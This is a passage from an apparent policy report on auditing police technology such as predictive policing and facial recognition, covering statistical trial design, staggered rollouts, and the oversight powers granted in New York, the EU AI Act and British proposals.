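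Purves and colleagues give an example of why this matters for place-based prediction. A department may use the software to decide which neighbourhoods get more officers, or commanders may first divide officers among neighbourhoods and then use the software only to choose streets. The software and its forecasts could be the same in both cases, but the first use is more likely to concentrate patrols in neighbourhoods that police have already watched heavily.

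Auditors should also check what goes into a score. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, ranked "prolific offenders" by giving them points for arrests and for being suspected of crimes. It gave extra points to people who appeared in five or more crime reports, even as victims or witnesses. Someone who was repeatedly burgled could therefore get a higher score. An auditor would find this by reading the scoring rules, without any statistics.

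### Why a before-and-after count is not enough

Police usually judge a new tool by comparing a year with it to the year before. For rare events such as use of force, chance alone can hide a real effect, such as a drop in a city's average from 100 uses of force a year to 90.

If incidents occur independently, each year's count varies by chance with a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average, or about 10 for an average of about 100. The difference between two years has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or about 14. The tool's real effect of ten incidents is smaller than this ordinary variation between years.

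The count would have to drop by about 28 for the fall to be statistically significant, and the chance of that is only about one in ten. More than one time in five, the second year would have more incidents than the first, and the tool would look harmful. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10% fall, the city would need about 1,500 incidents a year.

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't rule out other explanations for a change in crime. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, but they did not mention a comparison area in the announcement. Crime may have fallen across London. Regression to the mean could also have contributed, since the police had picked Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot.

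The cameras may still have helped. Finding out requires comparing Croydon with similar town centres that have no cameras, which is much easier if the police plan the comparison before they start.

### Introducing a tool one district at a time

Most departments cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once anyway, and auditors can use the delay. In a staggered rollout, every district eventually gets the tool if the results justify it, but a lottery decides the order. The districts still waiting are the comparison group. A city with 12 districts could do it like this:

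| Districts | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three drawn | Without | With | With | With |
| Next three | Without | Without | With | With |
| Next three | Without | Without | Without | With |
| Last three | Without | Without | Without | Without |

A city can introduce the tool in waves, using a lottery to decide which districts get it first, so that the audit can compare them with the districts still waiting. If crime falls across the city for some other reason, it should also fall in the waiting districts, so the audit will not credit the tool with the drop. São Paulo also introduced its police cameras in waves, but headquarters gave them first to units with more killings, which left a doubt about the result that a lottery would have avoided.

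The analysis should compare districts that have just received the tool with those still waiting for it, not with districts that received it earlier. If officers take months to learn the software, the early districts will still be changing, which would distort the estimate.

A staggered rollout removes the effect of citywide trends, but it needs more data because each comparison uses only some of the districts. By a rough calculation, the city above would need about 9,000 force incidents a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall, six times as many as the simple before-and-after comparison requires. Using several years of earlier records from each district could roughly halve the number of incidents needed.

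A city with 100 force incidents a year has too few to detect a 10% change by itself, however well it designs the rollout. It can measure changes in more frequent events, such as stops and searches, and in the share of searches that find something. To detect a change that small in force, several cities would have to run the same trial and combine their results.

The design has other drawbacks. If the tool works, people in the last districts wait a year for the benefit. The department must stop the vendor from updating the software halfway through, or at least record each update. If offenders move to a neighbouring district that is still waiting, crime there rises and the tool looks better than it is. If officers transfer between districts and take new habits with them, the tool's effect looks smaller than it is.

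Police chiefs may also object to a lottery because they want to start where crime is worst. They can do so without ruining the comparison by dividing the districts into high-crime and low-crime groups, starting with the high-crime group, and drawing lots within each.

A faster way to audit patrol maps is to choose randomly each day between the software's map and an analyst's, as in the PredPol trials. This gives many more comparisons, but it works only if yesterday's map doesn't affect today's patrol. Officers who remember where the software used to send them, as in Elizabeth Joh's example, would make the difference between the two maps harder to detect.

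### Do trials legitimise harmful tools?

Joh (2025) argues in *Police Technology Experiments* that police surveillance technologies function as experiments on human subjects. Police adopt tools that make mistakes or have unforeseen effects, and sometimes abandon them later. At the National Academies workshop, she cautioned against using these technologies experimentally and contrasted them with drugs, whose risks and benefits regulators weigh before the public can use them. A trial may also make a tool seem more respectable and its wider use seem inevitable.

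Events in London support this objection. The Metropolitan Police cited the success of Croydon when it announced plans for cameras across the city (*Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). Statewatch notes that the pilot results came out just as police and ministers were trying to legitimise wider use.

In August 2026, British Transport Police extended its railway facial recognition trial until November and expanded it to Underground stations, even though the system had scanned hundreds of thousands of faces without a correct alert. The force wanted to see how the technology performed in a different environment, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). A force could use that reason to keep extending a trial, since there is always another environment to test.

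However, a department that introduces a tool everywhere without a trial also experiments on the public, and learns less from it. A better answer to the objection is that the department should publish, before the trial, what result would end it, and an outsider should be able to enforce that rule. For example, a rule to stop the railway trial if fewer than half of the alerts were correct after scanning 300,000 faces would have ended it by June.

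The trial should also wait until the tool has passed laboratory tests and has a clear legal basis. A tool that fails either check should never be used on the street. Laboratory tests and tests on replayed data expose nobody to a wrongful stop, and tests with volunteers can measure how many people a system misses.

Some objections don't depend on whether the technology works. A trial might show that scanning every face in a town centre catches more suspects, but not whether the public should accept being scanned. Radiya-Dixit similarly warns that a good audit result does not "green-light" the technology. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, and Oakland's council voted in 2021 to ban both predictive policing and biometric surveillance. A council that considers a use wrong in principle can ban it without waiting for a trial.

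### What a small department can do

A department with 30 officers has no statistician and no separate districts across which to stagger a rollout. Jillian Carr (2017) notes that many police technology programs have been too small for their effects to be measured accurately. If every small department had to run its own trial, many of the results would be inconclusive.

The rest of the audit costs much less. Software can produce the log automatically if the contract requires it. A department that runs 40 facial recognition searches a year doesn't need a random sample, because an outsider can read all 40 cases in a few days. The department can also rely on a national laboratory's accuracy test, provided it uses the software version and threshold that were tested and checks that its own images are similar in quality to the test images.

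To measure effects on crime or force, a state could run one trial across many small departments and draw lots to decide which start first. *Policing's Information Problem* recommends creating "regulatory intermediaries" to help produce information about policing. Such a body could design the trial, collect the logs and publish the results. Until those results are available, a small department should ask the vendor for results from a similar place, measured against a comparison group. If there are none, the department has no good evidence that the tool will work, and it can wait for a larger department to test it.

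## What powers does an overseer of these tools need?

Even a well-designed audit achieves little if the police can withhold evidence or ignore the findings. Lawmakers in New York, the European Union and Britain have recently given overseers of police technology different powers. Most of these arrangements are too new to have much of a record, so the case for each power also depends on what boards, inspectors and courts have achieved in holding officers accountable.

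### Access to data and vendor contracts

An overseer can't audit a tool it doesn't know about. In 2019 and 2020, police officers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand tried software from the American company Clearview AI that searches billions of photographs copied from the internet. The privacy regulator in each country found out afterwards. A Canadian investigation led Clearview to leave the country in July 2020, which ended the federal police's use of the software. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner concluded that the federal police had broken the law, but could only recommend changes.

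All of these countries had enough overseers. *Oversight of Police Intelligence* (Bennett Moses, 2023) considers eight kinds that have some role in checking police intelligence work there, including professional standards units, privacy regulators, courts and the parties to a contract. It argues that the secrecy of this work and the complexity of the software both make oversight harder. Another overseer would not have discovered the Clearview trials sooner unless the police had a duty to report them.

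New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025) requires the police to give the city's Department of Investigation, on request, a list of every surveillance tool they use, with the data each one collects and the unit that controls the data. The department includes the inspector general for the NYPD. Every six months, the police must also report the tools they have acquired or dropped.

The department can also see the contract terms on who may access the data and how long that data is kept. The law doesn't mention terms on accuracy tests, software updates or search logs, which an auditor needs just as much. Chicago's police did not have their own copy of the algorithm behind their list of likely victims. A city should therefore write the overseer's rights into the contract before signing it, because a vendor has little reason to grant them later.

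There is a strong case for giving an overseer the right to see records, because nobody can use the other powers well without evidence. But that right is of little use if the records don't exist. The inspector general in Los Angeles could read the police department's files but still couldn't tell which stops officers had made because of the department's list of offenders.

### Approval before purchase

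Some American cities require the elected council to approve surveillance technology before the police acquire it. Some states and cities prohibit or restrict facial recognition by law, according to the Congressional Research Service. San Francisco did both in 2019. In March 2024 its voters loosened the approval rule to let police use a new tool for up to a year before asking the council. By then officers may depend on the tool, which would make the council less likely to refuse.

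The tools that council approval has stopped are hard to count, because a police chief who expects a refusal may never ask. Approval rules also tend to miss tools that the police don't buy. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance allowed facial recognition only in searches for particular suspects in serious cases. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts about wanted people for two years. The police chief had paused the alerts in April. An approval rule should therefore cover any police use of a tool's output, whoever owns the tool.

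New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56 of 2025* (2025) requires the police to publish a proposed policy at least 90 days before they use a new kind of tool, and it gives the public 45 days to comment. The police commissioner then considers the comments and issues the final version. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, had asked the council to give itself the power to approve these policies and to add ways of enforcing the law, but the 2025 law includes neither change.

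The European Union's AI Act settles some cases in advance. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A tool may still support an officer's own assessment if that assessment is based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act classes other software that assesses a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim as high-risk and requires it to meet strict standards (Gikay, 2026, *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*). Forecasts of where crime will happen are neither banned nor high-risk unless they involve profiling people.

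PredPol would therefore fall outside both categories. The Chronic Offender Program in Los Angeles might not count as AI, because analysts added up the points themselves. The high-risk standards were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A British police van looking for people who had broken court-imposed conditions would not qualify. Even for the permitted purposes, a national law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must authorise it beforehand unless there is an emergency.

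It is too early to say what the Act has prevented, since police forces rarely announce plans they have dropped. Dutch police abandoned their Crime Anticipation System ten months after the bans began, but that system forecast where crime would happen, which the Act allows.

The British academics Oswald, McCartney and colleagues would go further. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework*, they propose making it an offence to use such technology without first meeting the legal requirements, which would become stricter as the risk increased.

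| Risk | Example | What police would need before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Street cameras that switch on when a person is present | Follow the regulator's code and add the use to a public register |
| Medium | Retrospective facial recognition | Also notify the regulator and register the results of scientific tests |
| High | Live facial recognition, or software that detects violent behaviour | The regulator's approval of the science and of the particular use, and certified software |

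The medium rating for retrospective searches is debatable. Live scans intrude on more people, but most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States began with a stored image. Even so, a duty to register test results would probably have exposed the bias in Britain's national face database much sooner.

Approval takes money and time. Police staff told Oswald and colleagues that a rigorous evaluation can take up to 30% of a project's budget, which tempts forces to accept the supplier's assurances. A national regulator could test each product once, so that 43 forces don't each pay for similar tests. Forces would still have to check their own cameras and watchlists.

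The argument for prior approval is sensible but based on only a few cases, such as the late tests in Essex. There is no good evidence yet that councils or regulators are better than police chiefs at refusing bad tools. A council that approves everything would give tools undeserved legitimacy.

### Publication, and how New York did

Since 2020, New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act has required the police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool. Under the act, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 65 of 2020* (2020), the inspector general audits these policies and can publish recommendations.

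The police complied easily on paper. According to City & State (2024), the inspector general found in 2022 and again in 2024 that the department was putting distinct tools under a single policy. The second review, listed among the reports of the inspector's office (OIG-NYPD), covered five tools introduced in 2023, including a remotely operated robot called Digidog and a mobile biometric app from Idemia. The department had not issued a new policy for any of them. Another review found that the police had expanded their drone use without following their own supervision rules, according to amNewYork.

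Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said in New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025), "If the NYPD followed the law, we wouldn't need these bills." The package included Local Law 56, which requires the police to treat tools with different functions as distinct and gave them 270 days to rewrite their existing policies. The NYPD revised its facial recognition policy on 4 February 2026, within days of that deadline, so the revised policy is a fair test of the law.

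| What Local Law 56 requires | What the police published |
|---|---|
| The maker and product name of each tool | Two makers, Dataworks+ and Idemia, but no product names |
| A public explanation if the police withhold a name for safety reasons | None |
| The name of every outside body with access to the data | A statement that no outside body has direct access, although unnamed vendors may see data while doing their work |
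| Any potentially disparate impact on protected groups | A statement that the department does not believe there is any |
| A description of internal audits | Supervisors' inspections, and audits of computer activity if someone in the department requests one |

The New York Police Department relies on NIST tests to rule out disparate impacts. NIST doesn't test the department's own images or the way its investigators use the results, so the department has not shown that its searches treat all groups alike. If the police improperly leave out a name, the Department of Investigation may report the omission, but the law sets no penalty.

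Publishing the policy still had some value. After public comments on the draft, the department deleted a claim that its facial recognition software doesn't use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The policy also shows that three senior police officials can allow searches of photographs outside the department's own collection, and decide on uses the policy didn't foresee, without approval from anyone outside the department.

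New York City Council's *Local Law No. 55 of 2025* (2025) also requires the police to audit their own facial recognition searches each year and publish the totals. They must report how many searches ended in a possible match, a rejected image or no match, and which kinds of crime were involved. These totals would show whether reviewers approve nearly everything, but not whether their decisions are correct. If 10,000 searches led to 2,500 possible matches, the published figures would be the same whether 10 or 500 of the people matched were innocent.

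Publication probably works best when organised groups are ready to use what the police publish. In Los Angeles, activists and commissioners used the inspector general's findings to put pressure on the police chief that was hard to resist. In Virginia, a law required yearly figures, but some departments left out their searches. It is fairly safe to infer that publication helps, but the evidence that it is enough on its own is poor.

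### Orders to suspend a tool

An inspector who can only make recommendations depends on the police to agree to them. They often do, at least in principle. For example, the NYPD agreed to track the deployments of one of its special units, according to Amsterdam News' *NYPD accepts majority of oversight recommendations* (2025). But the Dutch police kept using their forecasting tool for years after auditors found that nobody had checked it for bias.

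Britain plans to give a new watchdog a stronger power. Seven kinds of body, including the ICO and the police inspectorate, now oversee police use of facial recognition and similar technology, according to the Home Office's *Options assessment*. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a single independent body that would take over and expand existing oversight roles. The Home Office says that, in extreme cases, a force that breaks the rules could face a court injunction stopping it from using the technology. Ministers have also promised independent tests for bias and a statutory code of practice.

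A court order would be more powerful than a recommendation, but it may come late because the watchdog would first have to notice the problem, gather evidence and persuade a judge. The force could keep using the tool in the meantime. A regulator may also hesitate to use its powers. The ICO can already order an organisation to stop processing personal data, but its audits of police facial recognition ended in recommendations.

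A quicker option would be a temporary order that expires after perhaps 90 days unless a judge extends it. The order could restrict a tool without switching it off. When police chiefs gave up the stricter match threshold for the national face database, a regulator could have used such an order to keep the threshold in place while someone checked how many of the leads lost under it were useful.

The best evidence for binding orders is a study which found that killings by police fell under American consent decrees with a monitor but not significantly under those without one. The study included few departments under decrees, and a decree covers far more than one piece of software, so the comparison with overseeing these tools is loose. A mistaken order to suspend a tool that works could also leave dangerous people at large, which is a good reason to give the police a quick appeal.

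### Sanctions for misuse

In Chicago, officers' misconduct fell after investigators sustained an allegation against them. Detectives may likewise be less likely to search the face of a neighbour or an ex-partner if they expect a penalty and an automatic log shows who ran each search.

New York's police threaten anyone who misuses facial recognition with "administrative and potentially criminal penalties", but their own supervisors or internal affairs investigate the allegations. Findings by the city's civilian complaint board have achieved little when the police decide what to do with them.

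Oswald and colleagues want the regulator to be able to prosecute. Their model is Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which makes certain kinds of surveillance a crime unless officials follow its rules. This would take the decision away from the force, but prosecutors would need to be willing to bring cases. Officers might also avoid lawful searches for fear of making a mistake, which would be another form of de-policing.

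Punishing the institution is harder. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million for banned uses, but each country decides how far those fines apply to public bodies. A fine on a police force also comes out of the budget that pays for everyone's policing. Compensation for the person harmed seems more useful, and Gikay recommends a single place where people can complain and seek redress. For that to work, police would have to tell people when a facial recognition search led to their arrest.

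There is reasonably good evidence that sanctions change officers' conduct, but it comes from cases of ordinary misconduct. Any claim about whether criminal penalties would improve the use of these tools is a guess.

### Secure funding

New York's inspector general now has a right to a great deal of information but few staff to review it. Even with its vacancies filled, the office would have about one investigator for every 2,400 officers, according to Hoodline (2026). That is about 14 people for a force of roughly 34,000, covering everything from stops to drones. The inspector general, Jeanene Barrett, announced that she had left in December 2025, and the city's directory still listed her months later.

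Money limits what the office can audit. Jocelyn Strauber, then head of the Department of Investigation, told the city council that a full yearly audit of all the police's surveillance tools was not feasible, according to citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits* (2025). Her staff instead chose the tools of greatest public concern. That is a reasonable way to use limited time, but it will probably miss tools the public doesn't know about.

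The office also has to follow up on its earlier work. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (2026) describes a yearly report on the status of 275 recommendations. Such a report takes fewer resources than most ways of keeping up pressure, but it still requires staff time.

A fixed formula gives an overseer's budget some protection. New York's charter sets the size of the civilian complaint board at 0.65% of the number of police officers, unless the mayor declares a financial need for less. But the formula has not kept pace with complaints, and the board has closed many of them without an investigation for lack of money. For software, tying funding to what the police spend on tools would make more sense. A 3% charge on the £11 million that Britain is investing in facial recognition vans would raise £330,000, slightly more than the railway trial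 cost.

The need for adequate funding is one of the firmest conclusions about overseers' powers, because the closed complaints and the audits nobody could do are direct evidence of what too little money prevents. A well-funded overseer may still be ineffective if the police ignore it.

### Banning these tools or auditing them

The British consultation drew out four positions on the purpose of this oversight. Police leaders and ministers mostly want to adopt useful tools quickly, under common standards. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), the government has proposed buying police technology nationally to save money and deploy it faster. Supporters cite results such as those from the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, where the Home Office reports that police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions.

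The case for speed would be weaker if evidence showed that police would soon have found most of the people they arrest even without these tools. It would also be weaker if a tool bought for the whole country had a serious flaw, because the flaw would affect every force at once, as the bias in the national face database did. That bias does not weaken the case for national standards, because a national laboratory found it.

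William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, doubts that police forces can be left to check themselves. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he reports that live facial recognition practice differs between the forces he has observed. He says oversight must include powers of audit, inspection and compliance. He welcomes the planned watchdog but asks whether it will have enough money and expertise, and who will judge whether a given use is acceptable. The bill that would settle these questions had not yet reached Parliament. The ICO supports responsible use of the technology, but in *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) it insists that data protection law remain central, so the ICO and the new watchdog would have to agree on who does what.

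Webster's argument would be weaker if police forces regularly found and fixed their own faults before outsiders got involved. Essex is only a partial example of this, because it paused its cameras after outside researchers tested them.

Oswald and colleagues would prohibit the use of these tools unless the law specifically authorises it. They argue that voluntary standards failed in British forensic science and that police are susceptible to "snake oil" from vendors. The main risk is that authorisation becomes a formality. If, after several years, a regulator had refused almost no applications and approved tools made as many mistakes as unapproved ones once did, the system would be adding expense without protecting the public. Gikay also favours independent authorisation, but only for deployments that need extra scrutiny, and warns that unworkable standards could make the tools useless.

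Campaigners often want a ban or a moratorium. StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search, says British police have repeatedly introduced biometric surveillance first and looked for a legal justification later. Big Brother Watch makes a similar complaint in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) about how far facial recognition has spread without a specific law. Some opponents also think audits help these tools spread, because a force can fix the faults an auditor finds and then cite the result as approval. The Metropolitan Police did cite the Croydon trial when they announced cameras across London.

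Others treat oversight as a route to abolition. When New York City Council passed its package, David Siffert of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project called transparency "an important first step towards dismantling" mass surveillance. The Los Angeles audit supports that view, since it helped to end Operation LASER. It would be hard to argue that audits mainly legitimise bad programs if they regularly ended them, but the campaigners who argue this would be right if most audited tools spread further with their worst faults intact.

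A ban also needs evidence to support it. Gikay argues that a ban would have prevented British police from learning how to use facial recognition safely, and from arresting more than 900 wanted people in a single year. The first point is only partly right, because researchers can still measure accuracy with volunteers during a ban on operational use. But they can't learn from those tests whether the cameras reduce crime or how officers treat the people they stop. Police might also have caught some of the wanted people without facial recognition.

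The strongest evidence against a ban would be that police kept using the banned tool out of public view, through a federal agency, a shop's cameras or a private network like the one in New Orleans. A city that bans a tool therefore still needs an inspector who can check whether officers have stopped using it.
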